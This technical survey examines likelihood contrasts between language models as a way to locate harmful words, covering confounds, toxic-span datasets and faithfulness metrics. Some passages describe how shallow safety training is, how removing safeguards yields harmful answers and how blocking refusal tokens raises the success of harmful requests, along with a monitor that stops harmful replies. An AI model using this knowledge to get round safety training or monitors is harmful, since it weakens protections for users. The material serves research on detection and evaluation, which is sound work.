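Dialect can also enter a contrast between a base model and a safety-trained one, even without a toxicity dataset. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, which scores possible answers by how likely people are to prefer them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English than to equivalent texts in white mainstream English. A chatbot trained with such a reward model may learn to avoid the dialect. Words typical of the dialect would then score high when the base model is $H$ and the chatbot is $C$.

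### What safety training changes

A safety-trained model also learns to sound like an assistant. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the difference between a base model and its chat version comes from this change in style. They had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts and checked how highly the base model ranked each token of the answers. For Llama-2, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first. Across three pairs of models, only 5–7% of tokens ranked below third.

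Most of the tokens whose likelihood had shifted were stylistic, such as "However", "Here" and the "Thank" that opens a friendly reply. Others belonged to refusals and disclaimers, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as the answer went on.

Ranks can miss differences that a likelihood contrast would show. A token with a probability of 0.9 under one model and 0.4 under the other may rank first under both, but its log ratio is 0.81. Lin and colleagues also used the chat model's own answers, whereas a search for harm usually involves text that a safety-trained model would not write.

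In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) collected harmful answers to 330 harmful requests from a chatbot whose safeguards they had removed. At each token in these answers, they calculated the divergence between safety-trained and base versions of Llama and Gemma. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on.

In a set of instructions, the dangerous details usually come after the opening. If the two models make nearly the same predictions for that later text, those details will get scores near zero. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to find the dangerous part of an answer.

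In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of chat training a model could acquire just by choosing different words. They trained a base model to imitate the chat model by changing only its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the possible next tokens. This removed all the unsafe and toxic answers in their tests, just as full training had. It also removed nearly all the difference between the two models' predictions for the first ten or so tokens. But it achieved only 58% of the improvement in mathematics, so chat training does more than change a model's style.

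Calling these tokens "stylistic" is slightly misleading, because some of them help to keep a model safe. Blocking the 50 tokens identified in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* raised the success rate of harmful requests by 8 percentage points, while blocking 50 random tokens raised it by only half a point. Even so, an answer that lacks the word "cannot" is not necessarily harmful.

### Formatting at the points of greatest disagreement

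Two chat models can differ most in something even more trivial. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on real user prompts. In one experiment, they looked for the positions where the versions disagreed most, using this score:

$$\frac{\text{divergence between the two models' predictions}}{\text{entropy of model 1} + \text{entropy of model 2}}$$

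*Entropy* measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Kempf and colleagues had both versions continue the answer 20 times from each of the highest-scoring positions, then used a language model to describe the differences.

The two versions differed mainly in formatting. In an answer about a system of equations, one version always put the formula between double dollar signs, while the other always used single ones. In a reply to a request for an anniversary message, one version started a heading with "##" in all 20 continuations, while the other used bold text.

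The score's formula contributes to this result. Models often give nearly all the probability to one way of formatting a heading, so both entropies are small, and dividing by them makes the score very large. But the plain log ratio would have much the same problem. If one model gives "##" a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.001, the log ratio is 6.9, which is higher than for most insults.

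Neither version of Gemini was a harm model, so there may have been little of interest to find. The experiment still shows that the largest differences between two closely related models can be in formatting, as with the capitalised headings that Diff Mining found. Anyone interpreting a list of high-scoring tokens should therefore first check how many are punctuation, markup or standard openings.

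### Matching harmful and harmless texts

The most direct way to stop a surface marker from scoring high is to make it equally common in both models' training data. For the Waseem dataset, Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random tweets that contain words like "football", since few of these will be abusive. They also suggest limiting the number of posts per author.

Dixon and colleagues tested this approach on identity terms. They added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen so that comments containing a term such as "gay" were toxic no more often than other comments of the same length. They accounted for length because toxic comments tend to be short. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences containing many different identity terms, such as "I am gay" and "I hate all gay people". The AUROC rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding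 the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed. The gain is modest, but the added passages enlarged the training data by less than 4%.

Sabadin and colleagues describe an earlier test of four classifiers, which almost always recognised harmless swearing ("That's a great fucking idea") as harmless. But the classifiers were right in only about 18% to 40% of cases where people used a slur for their own group in a friendly or proud way. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that contain many examples of harmless swearing but few of slurs used this way.

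It is best to match on both topic and author group. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted a large set of tweets into topics and estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. Most topics had no connection with the dialect, but a few were both more common in it and more often labelled abusive. If we matched only on dialect, the words of those topics would still score high. To find topics that need matching, *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) recommends using a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, and then checking the groups by hand.

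Matching can't correct wrong labels. Suppose both sets of training texts contain the same share of African American English, but annotators have mistaken friendly uses of "ass" for insults. The dialect no longer scores high, but "ass" still does, because the mislabeled texts remain in the harmful set. People who know the dialect would need to relabel those texts to fix this.

In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to recognise toxic text while suppressing the features that would reveal African American English. This substantially reduced false alarms on text in that dialect and had little effect on overall performance. This suggests that a good toxicity detector doesn't need most of the dialect signal, although nobody has shown that the same technique works for a pair of language models.

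Matched sentences can also help check a finished pair of models. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, point out that toxicity classifiers label "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight". If the total log ratio between the two models is much higher for the first sentence than for the second, the pair has learned to associate the word "gay" with harm.

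### Subtracting a second contrast

If retraining the harm model takes too much compute, researchers can estimate how much of each score comes from the topic and subtract it. This requires a third model, $T$, trained on harmless texts about the same topic as the harmful ones. The contrast between $T$ and $C$ shows which words score high because of the topic alone.

Suppose we train $H$ on abusive football tweets, $C$ on harmless tweets on all subjects, and $T$ on harmless football tweets. Here are made-up probabilities for "That commentator is a clown".

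| Token | $p_H$ | $p_C$ | $p_T$ | $H$ against $C$ | $T$ against $C$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| commentator | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 4.09 | 3.91 | 0.18 |
| is | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| a | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| clown | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 3.00 | −0.69 | 3.69 |

In the original contrast, "commentator" scores higher than "clown". But nearly all of the score for "commentator" comes from the topic, and after the subtraction only "clown" has a high score.

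The comparison model cancels out in this calculation:

$$\big[\log p_H(x_t) - \log p_C(x_t)\big] - \big[\log p_T(x_t) - \log p_C(x_t)\big] = \log p_H(x_t) - \log p_T(x_t)$$

So a full subtraction gives the same result as using $T$ as the comparison model from the start. Calculating the two contrasts separately is still useful because the second one shows which words get their scores from the topic. It also makes it possible to subtract only part of the second contrast if $T$ had little training data and its estimates are unreliable. Subtracting half would leave "commentator" with 2.14 and "clown" with 3.34, still in the right order.

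Figures from Xu and colleagues allow a rough correction on real data. Harmless tweets in white-aligned English have an average contrast of 0.92, probably in large part because the second model had trained on comments rather than tweets. Subtracting this average from the others leaves 0.23 for toxic tweets, 0.11 for harmless tweets in African American English and 0.27 for harmless tweets that mention a minority. About four fifths of the toxic tweets' contrast therefore also appears in harmless ones. The tweets that mention a minority still have the highest average because the tweets used for the correction weren't about minorities, so correcting for identity terms requires harmless texts that contain them.

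A close match can also remove too much. If the harmful texts are instructions for making a poison and $T$ was trained on chemistry textbooks, the names of the ingredients will lose most of their scores, even though those names may be what makes the instructions dangerous. Subtraction can't separate topic from harm when the topic is part of the harm.

### Background models and masked words

Sometimes there are no harmless texts on the same topic. Ren and colleagues' method for recognising unfamiliar DNA suggests a possible substitute. It uses a *background model* trained on altered copies of the main model's training data. For harmful text, one could randomly replace some of the words in the harm model's training texts and train the comparison model on the result. The comparison model would still learn that "football" is common in these texts, so much of the word's score would cancel out.

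A common insult would lose much of its score for the same reason. Fixed phrases and headings might score higher, because random replacements break them up, so the background model can't learn them as well. A background model is therefore useful for removing the effect of word frequency, but it is a poor way to tell harm from other habits of harmful writers.

*Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, the authorship study mentioned earlier, removes the topic from a text before comparing models. Its method, LambdaG, replaces most content words with symbols for their part of speech and keeps grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Language models trained on the result can learn how someone builds sentences but not what they write about, which is useful for identifying authors. In a search for harm, the same step would turn "That commentator is a clown" into something like "That NOUN is a NOUN",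 removing the insult along with the topic.

The masked version is more useful as a check. The check involves training both models on masked texts and repeating the earlier test, this time on harmless texts from the harm model's source. An average score well above zero would be evidence of differences in grammar, dialect or layout, which probably affect the original scores too.

Masking only selected words, such as team names or identity terms, would leave most insults visible, but someone has to choose the words. When Razo and Kübler asked three native speakers to check a published list of 551 abusive words, the speakers disagreed with the list on 269, including "aloof" and "gossip". Harmless topic words are no easier to list, since a word like "cotton" can be what makes a joke racist.

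### Markers as evidence for detection

A surface marker can be good evidence that a text or model is harmful even if it isn't what makes it harmful. Kempf and colleagues also studied a version of the chat model Qwen trained to give risky financial advice. They compared its answers to ordinary prompts with those of the original model. The harmful version gave noticeably worse advice in only 3.4% of cases, but its answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Answer length differed clearly for 82.6% of the prompts, and in 94.2% of these the harmful version gave the shorter answer. The length of an answer is therefore a much better clue to which model had the harmful training than the advice in it, although making the answers longer would not make them safer.

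A marker helps detect harm only while the two occur together. Football words helped a classifier find abuse within the Waseem dataset, but then led it to flag hundreds of harmless tweets about sport. Spammers and abusers can also avoid a marker if they know a filter uses it.

Even a marker that improves detection overall can be unfair to some people. If a site uses likelihood contrasts to decide which comments moderators should read first, it should measure false alarms separately for each dialect and for comments that mention different groups. It should also be careful about showing moderators which words scored high, because a correctly flagged comment can have "gay" highlighted when other words make it toxic.

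## Comparing the scores with spans that people marked as harmful

The most direct way to test a likelihood contrast is to have people mark the harmful words in a set of texts and check whether the contrast gives those words high scores. Researchers have already used such *marked spans* to test word lists, classifiers and trained taggers. Their results show how well a likelihood contrast would have to do to be worth using.

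### Who marked the spans and how far they agreed

The best-known set of marked spans comes from the competition described in *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021). It covers 10,629 comments from Civil Comments. Most raters had already judged each comment toxic. Up to seven crowdworkers then highlighted the words that made each comment toxic, and a character counts as toxic if most of them highlighted it. Most of the spans are single words, such as "stupid" and "idiot".

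The crowdworkers agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.61 on a first sample of 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 on larger ones. Some labels are wrong. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Salemi, Sabri and colleagues, 2021) describes a comment that calls people liars and thugs, but whose only marked span is "r one th", a fragment of "for one thing".

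HateXplain is a set of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Annotators classified each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues, 2023) says that the dataset's makers report no agreement figure for the highlighting. Some of the labels for whole posts are also doubtful. The classifier in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) disagreed with 597 of 1,922 test labels, and two researchers who reviewed these cases found 335 of them problematic. That is 17% of the test set, and the share could be higher because they didn't check the posts where the classifier agreed with the label.

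Agreement was much higher for *ToxiSpanSE*, in which Sarker, Sultana and colleagues (2023) collected comments that programmers wrote while reviewing each other's code. Two annotators followed a written guide to mark spans in 3,757 toxic comments. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, was 0.81. The annotators still differed at least partly on 928 comments, about a quarter, and settled these by discussion. The guide treats swearing as toxic, so "Oh, shit" is marked in the friendly remark "Oh, shit, you're right". A method could reasonably give these words low scores, but that would count against it on this dataset.

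Researchers continue to publish new datasets with toxic spans. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) has 11,498 examples, which also have labels for the group under attack. Arshad, Saleem and Hussain (2026), in *MUTEX*, present 14,342 Urdu texts with a kappa of 0.82. But the spans don't always come from people. *ToxiTrace* (2026), which covers Chinese, takes the words that most influence a toxicity classifier and has a language model refine them into spans. If a likelihood contrast matched those spans, this would show only that two automatic methods agree.

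### Calculating a span F1

Span F1 combines precision, the share of highlighted characters that people marked, with recall, the share of marked characters that the method highlighted. If $Y$ is the set of highlighted characters and $T$ is the set of marked ones,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|Y \cap T|}{|Y|+|T|}$$

Suppose annotators marked "utter clown" (11 characters, including the space) in the boiled-egg reply. If we highlight only the token with the highest log ratio, "utter", precision is 5/5 and recall is 5/11, so F1 is 10/16, or 0.63. The table shows how much the score depends on where the marked and highlighted spans begin and end.

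| What the method highlights | People marked "utter clown" | People marked "clown" | People marked nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "utter" | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| "you utter clown" | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The whole reply | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If people marked only "clown", the top-scoring token gets no credit, although it is next to the insult. Adding one word on either side raises F1 in both cases. Likelihood contrasts often give the high score to the word before an insult, so it makes sense to report results both with and without the neighbouring words.

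The last column follows the competition's rule that a text without a marked span scores 1 if nothing is highlighted and 0 if anything is. The final result is the average score over all texts. Sarker and colleagues use the same rule but count tokens instead of characters, and they report results separately for sentences with and without spans.

Scores on comments with no marked span are best reported separately, because a useless method can do well on them. These comments make up 19.7% of the SemEval test set, so a program that never highlights anything scores 0.20 overall. A likelihood contrast that always highlights its top token can't score above 0.80, however well it ranks the tokens.

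### The scores to beat

The table shows results on the SemEval test set. The results for the word-level random baseline and the first two word lists are from Salemi and colleagues, and most of the others are from the competition overview.

| Method | Learns from marked spans? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marking characters at random | No | 0.12 |
| Marking words at random | No | 0.17 |
| Marking nothing | No | 0.20 |
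| List of 1,616 hate words | No | 0.33 |
| The same list plus words with negative sentiment | No | 0.42 |
| Explanations of a toxicity classifier's verdicts | Only to set a cut-off | 0.38–0.61 |
| Word list built from marked spans | Yes | 0.65 |
| Winning combination of taggers | Yes | 0.71 |

The fairest comparison for a likelihood contrast is with the classifier explanations, because neither method learns from marked spans. The explanations estimate how much each word contributed to a classification. A likelihood contrast with an F1 below 0.42 would do worse than looking words up in two ready-made lists.

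The word list built from marked spans scores within 0.06 of the winner because so many spans are common insults. A good overall score may therefore show only that a method can find words such as "idiot". Salemi and colleagues used a classifier's attention, a measure of which words it weights most heavily, and found 78% of the single-word spans but only 16% of the longer spans in full. Results for these two groups are worth reporting separately.

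Salemi and colleagues also found that many of their system's errors came from deciding whether to highlight anything. The system highlighted words only in comments it had first classified as hateful. When they gave it the correct classifications, F1 rose from about 0.6 to 0.81.

On code review comments, a list of 167 words reached an F1 of 0.69 on sentences with marked spans, while the best trained model reached 0.88. The word list was slightly better on sentences without spans, wrongly highlighting something in about 5% of them, compared with 8% for the trained model. One of the trained model's false alarms was "WTF", the name of a software library.

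Newer results are not much higher. Arshad and colleagues report an F1 of 0.60 for their best Urdu tagger, despite high agreement among their annotators. They give 0.71 as the best published result on English spans, about the same as the 2021 competition winner's. Language models have improved so much since then that inconsistent labels may now be limiting the scores.

### A contrast of word counts tested on human spans

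In the competition, Rusert (2021) tested a simple method related to the likelihood contrast in *NLP UIOWA at Semeval-2021 Task 5*. He added a constant to each word's counts in toxic and harmless texts, divided the toxic count by the harmless count, and highlighted every word with a ratio of at least 5. This is close to the context-free contrast behind keyness statistics, but it uses raw counts instead of relative frequencies.

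The results depended heavily on which texts the counts came from. F1 was 0.46 with a collection of 13,240 tweets labelled as offensive or not offensive, but only 0.23 with comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and 0.08 with another collection of tweets.

The raw counts probably explain much of this variation. About one in ten of the Wikipedia comments is toxic, so a word must be roughly 45 times as frequent in toxic comments as in harmless ones to reach a ratio of 5. Many insults would fall short of that. In the collection with the lowest score, toxic tweets greatly outnumber harmless ones. If there is five times as much toxic text as harmless text, even a word that is equally frequent in both, such as "the", has a ratio of 5. Using relative frequencies would avoid this problem.

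With the best collection, the ratio did about as well as deleting words until a classifier no longer labeled the text toxic (0.45), but worse than using the classifier's attention (0.50). So simple word counts can work about as well as some explanations of neural classifiers, at least when the collection suits the method.

All of these figures may be too low because of a technical error. Rusert examined 100 texts in which his best system had missed a span, and in 75 of them there were problems converting tokens back into character positions. In one comment, the system correctly selected "dumb" but highlighted "thin", from the next word, "things". Anyone testing a likelihood contrast this way should first check that converting the marked words into tokens and back gives the same words.

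### Performance on texts from another website

Schouten and colleagues tested three kinds of methods on both SemEval and HateXplain, training them on one dataset and testing them on the same one or the other. The explanations in this table come from *integrated gradients*, a method that estimates how much each token contributes to a classifier's output. For the ready-made list, the table gives the better-scoring version for each dataset. All figures are F1 scores on toxic texts, and the methods had the toxic label as input.

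| Method | SemEval, trained on SemEval | SemEval, trained on HateXplain | HateXplain, trained on HateXplain | HateXplain, trained on SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made word list | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Word list built from marked spans | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Classifier explanations | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Trained tagger | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

The trained tagger was best when the training and test texts came from the same dataset, but it did worse than a ready-made word list when they came from different datasets. The score of the list built from marked spans dropped even more, probably because insults and annotation habits differ between sites.

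A harm model is also trained on a particular collection, so its scores would probably be less accurate on another site. It should therefore be tested on at least one dataset from a site it was not trained on, with the ready-made list as the baseline.

Tests should also include harmless texts. When Schouten and colleagues ran the same HateXplain methods on harmless posts, the explanations left only 7% of the posts unmarked and the tagger left 12%. They had tuned the methods on toxic posts, so this is not a fair measure of what they can do. But a likelihood contrast that highlights a fixed share of every text would mark words in every harmless text too, which is another reason to use one cut-off for all texts.

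Schouten and colleagues examined 450 errors by hand. They considered the human label doubtful in 41% of the HateXplain errors and 24% of the SemEval errors. In other cases, the method was clearly wrong. For example, in a post telling Republicans that they were hated and unwelcome, a method highlighted "republican", which named the target. A likelihood contrast could easily make the same mistake, since the names of groups are often surface markers.

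### Harm that no span captures

Rusert gives "Religious people no longer have a place in this country" as an example of a toxic sentence in which no single word is toxic. A likelihood contrast might reasonably spread its score over the whole sentence. But if annotators marked no span, highlighting any part of the sentence would receive a score of zero.

The SemEval instructions make such cases hard to interpret. Annotators had to highlight nothing if the comment was not toxic, but also if the whole comment should have been highlighted. A comment can also end up without a span because the annotators disagreed, for example if three annotators each highlighted a different word and no word had a majority. This may be why "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove" has no marked span, although its insult is obvious.

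Annotators also differ in how much of a phrase they mark. In the Urdu guidelines' example, "John has a disgusting mindset", both "disgusting" and "mindset" are marked. But replacing "disgusting" with "cheerful" would remove the insult and leave "mindset" harmless. So even a correctly marked span can contain words that aren't harm-relevant on their own.

The spans people marked show what readers object to, not what drives a classifier's output or what a model would learn from a text. SemEval, HateXplain and ToxiSpanSE also consist of things people wrote to or about each other, so they are a poor guide to harmful chatbot answers, such as instructions for breaking into someone's email.

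### The FineHarm comparison

Li, Sheng and their co-authors did test a likelihood contrast on such answers. In *From Judgment to Interference*, they wanted to train a monitor that reads a chatbot's reply as it appears and stops it if it becomes harmful. This required labels for individual tokens, so Li and colleagues created the dataset FineHarm and tried three ways of labelling it:

- The *difference* labels mark tokens whose probabilities under an uncensored and a safety-trained model differ by about 0.5 or more.
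- The *deletion* labels mark the words that the language model GPT-4o-mini removed when told to make a reply harmless by deleting as little as possible.
- The *content-word* labels mark all the nouns, verbs and adjectives in every sentence that a language model had judged harmful.

They had already rejected the first two after inspecting them by hand. They also trained a monitor with 1.5 billion parameters on each kind of label.

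| Labels | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies not flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 99.2% | 82.6% | 89.9 |
| Deletion | 91.0% | 94.4% | 92.8 |
| Content word | 98.0% | 97.9% | 97.9 |

The experiment doesn't measure how well a method locates harmful words. Its macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores for whole replies, one for the harmless replies and one for the harmful ones. The monitor counts the tokens it classifies as harmful and flags the reply once there are enough of them, so the score is the same whether those tokens are "crack" and "password" or "the" and "of". The likelihood contrast has the lowest score, but that doesn't show that it is the worst way to locate harmful words.

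Labels could do well on this test without showing which words make a reply harmful. For example, a monitor could learn to tell harmful replies from harmless ones using labels that mark every word of the harmful replies and no words of the harmless ones. The training also included the correct verdict for each whole reply, which could compensate for poor token labels.

The winning rule does little to show which words within a sentence are harmful. In most of the harmful replies, 46.0% of the sentences and 32.8% of the words have a harmful label. If harmful sentences are about as long as the others, the rule marks roughly 71% of the words in them. In the boiled-egg reply, it would mark "Ask", "grown-up", "utter" and "clown". The deletion labels are much closer to the definition of harm-relevant content, since they mark words whose removal is supposed to make the reply harmless, but they led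 to a worse monitor.

The monitor trained on the difference labels missed almost no harmful replies but flagged about one in six harmless ones. One possible reason is that the 0.5 cut-off favours very predictable tokens, many of which are also common in harmless replies.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the log ratios of two neural language models with spans that people marked. Rusert had human-marked spans but used word counts instead of language models, while Li and colleagues used two language models but had no human-marked spans. Such a comparison may exist elsewhere, but neither the results for other methods nor the FineHarm figures can substitute for it.

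This comparison would not be hard to run. The toxic and non-toxic comment models from DExperts are an obvious pair to try because they were trained on Civil Comments, which is also the source of the SemEval texts. But one would have to retrain them without the SemEval comments. Otherwise, the toxic model might give the test comments high probabilities simply because they were in its training data.

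The next step is to sum the token scores within each word and use the SemEval training comments to choose a single cut-off. One can then calculate F1 on the test comments, separately for single-word spans, longer spans and comments without spans.

A second measure needs no cut-off. For each comment with a marked span, it compares every marked word with every unmarked word and gives the share of pairs in which the marked word has the higher log ratio. Random scores would average 0.5. In the boiled-egg reply, if people marked "utter clown", "utter" outscores all four unmarked words but "clown" outscores only "a", which gives 5/8, or 0.63. If they marked only "clown", the result is 1/5, or 0.20, well below chance.

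An evaluation should calculate the same two measures for a ready-made word list and for the ratio of each word's relative frequencies in the two models' training texts. If the neural models do no better than the frequency ratio, their use of context isn't helping to find the words that people mark.

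## Testing whether removing the high-scoring words changes the verdict

Comparing token scores with marked spans measures the scores' *plausibility*, which is how well they agree with people. It doesn't measure their *faithfulness*, which is how well they reflect what determines the output. Suppose a toxicity classifier flags the boiled-egg reply because of "grown-up", which appeared mostly in insults in its training data. Highlighting "clown" would be plausible, but a faithful explanation would highlight "grown-up", even if readers found that odd. The usual test of faithfulness is to remove the highest-scoring words and see how much the output changes.

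### Which output the scores should explain

Word scores can only be faithful to a particular output. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) had a language model answer 120 questions and scored the words of each prompt by their influence on the answer. Scoring by influence on an answer token's log probability ranked the words noticeably differently from scoring by influence on its probability (rank correlation 0.47), even though a more probable token always has a higher log probability. Nguyen concludes that a faithfulness test must measure the same quantity that the scores explain.

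For a likelihood contrast, that quantity is the log likelihood ratio of the text. The token scores add up to it exactly because of the chain rule, a property known as *completeness*. Some other methods achieve completeness only approximately, so checking it is useful for those methods. A likelihood contrast always passes this check, so passing is no evidence that its scores are useful.

In Nguyen's experiment, completeness (whether the scores add up to the correct total) was a poor guide to how well the scores ranked words. The sum of the integrated gradients scores often missed the correct total by about half or more. Yet for 91% of the answer tokens, removing words in order of their scores lowered the model's output faster than removing them in random order.

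Even for the two-model ratio, the scores don't show what removing a word would do, because the later tokens get new scores. If $s'_t$ is the new score of a later token $t$, deleting token $k$ lowers the total by

$$s_k + \sum_{t>k}(s_t - s'_t)$$

In the boiled-egg reply, "utter" scores 3.69 and "clown" scores 0.22. Suppose that without "utter", the probability of "clown" is 0.01 under the harm model and 0.0004 under the comparison model. The score for "clown" then rises to 3.22. If the full stop still scores zero, deleting "utter" lowers the total by only 3.69 + 0.22 − 3.22 = 0.69.

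We can test whether the words that favour the harm model also matter to a separate judge, such as a toxicity classifier or a human reader, by removing those words and asking the judge for a new verdict. A bad result would show that the contrast is a poor guide to the judge's verdicts, though the contrast could still describe the two models accurately. For someone looking for harmful words, predicting the judge's verdict is usually more useful than describing how the models differ.

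### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

Let $f(x)$ be the judge's harm score for text $x$, from 0 to 1, and let $T_k$ be the $k$ tokens with the highest likelihood contrasts. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the harm score falls when we remove these tokens. *Sufficiency* is how far it falls when we keep only them.

$$\text{comp}_k = f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k) \qquad\qquad \text{suff}_k = f(x) - f(T_k)$$

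A good method has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Here is a made-up example in which $k$ is 20% of the tokens.

| What the judge reads | Harm score | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole text | 0.90 | |
| The text without its top 20% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| The text without a random 20% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Only the top 20% | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.55. Removing random tokens lowers the score by 0.10, so the likelihood contrast beats random removal by 0.45. Sufficiency is 0.20, which looks good, but it also needs a random comparison. If a random 20% of the tokens also scored 0.70 on their own, that would mean the judge gives high scores to almost any fragment.

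*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts changed verdicts instead of measuring the size of the change. With a cut-off of 0.5, removing the top 20% changes the verdict in the example, while removing a random 20% does not. This count suits a filter that either blocks a text or lets it through, but it treats a fall from 0.90 to 0.51 as no change. The paper also removes the same number of tokens for each method it compares. This matters for likelihood contrasts because removing the neighbours of each high-scoring token as well takes out more text.

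The result depends on the chosen percentage, so it is better to remove more and more of the text and plot the harm score at each step. The average fall over all the steps is the *area over the perturbation curve*, or *AOPC*:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x \setminus T_i)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps and $T_i$ is everything removed by step $i$. The next table continues the example in five steps.

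| Order of removal | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest contrast first | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Random | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

Even a perfect method can't always get a high AOPC. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate this with two models that each add up four weighted inputs, so the correct scores are known. The first model's weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second's are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Removing the inputs in the correct order gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one input.

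Redundancy also lowers the best possible AOPC. If a comment contains two insults and either is enough for a harmful verdict, removing only one doesn't change the verdict. In another of Edin and colleagues' examples, the best possible AOPC is 0.60 when either input of a pair is enough and 0.925 when the model needs both. A likelihood contrast may therefore get a lower AOPC on comments with several insults than on comments with one, even if it ranks the words equally well.

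Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal could give for the same text and judge, and to rescale the result:

$$\text{normalized AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

If the limits in our example are 0.20 and 0.80, the likelihood contrast scores 0.92 and the random order scores 0.45. Trying every order is feasible only for very short texts, so Edin and colleagues also offer an approximate search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. For a 20-word comment, keeping five orders means running the judge roughly 1,000 times for each limit.

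Normalization matters most when comparing results from different judges. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the upper limit on AOPC averaged 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible result with the first classifier but weak with the second.

### Why sufficiency is hard to interpret

Sufficiency often fails to distinguish between methods. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of finding the prompt words behind a chat model's answers on two tasks. Its own method had substantially higher comprehensiveness than the others on both tasks, but all the methods had similar sufficiency.

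In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) studied what sufficiency measures when people choose the words. They trained four small language models to classify texts from several datasets, including HateXplain, and compared each model's confidence in the correct label on the full text with its confidence on the human-marked words alone. If low sufficiency meant that the marked words were especially informative, the models should have been more accurate on texts with low sufficiency scores.

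The opposite was generally true. Kamp and colleagues compared the 10% of texts with the highest sufficiency and the 10% with the lowest, using models trained to pay attention to the marked words. On arguments about unfamiliar topics, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher in the high-sufficiency group. On versions of HateXplain, the gap was 15 points for BERT, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT. They conclude that sufficiency mainly reflects how the rest of the text affects the prediction, and they suggest calling it *contextual impact*.

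Part of this pattern may follow from arithmetic. Confidence in the correct label can fall a long way only if it was high to begin with, and a model with high confidence in the correct label is usually right. A test of likelihood contrasts can avoid this problem by comparing different choices of words to remove from the same texts, so that each choice has the same starting score.

Kamp and colleagues also found that sufficiency on HateXplain was better when they kept every word that at least one annotator had marked than when they kept only the words all annotators had marked. They take this as a reason to value annotators' differing views. But the first set is also larger, which could explain some of the improvement.

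### Broken sentences and replacement words

Deleting words can leave text unlike anything in the judge's training data. If we remove "grown-up" and "clown" from the boiled-egg reply, we get "Ask a, you utter." A classifier might give this a low score because the insult is gone, or because few broken sentences in its training data were labelled harmful. Comparing with random deletions helps, since they break sentences too. But removing a rare word like "commentator" usually does more damage than removing a common one like "a", so the randomly deleted words should be about as common as the high-scoring ones.

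Researchers often replace words instead of deleting them, and there is no standard replacement. Edin and colleagues use the mask token, which stands for a hidden word. GPT-2 has no mask token, so they use its end-of-text token instead. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces each word's internal representation with zeros, which correspond to no real word. Kamp and colleagues found that deleting and masking gave similar sufficiency scores on average, though the scores for individual texts may still differ.

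In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that an explanation is meaningful only relative to choices like these, including what the missing words are compared with. They cite an earlier comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

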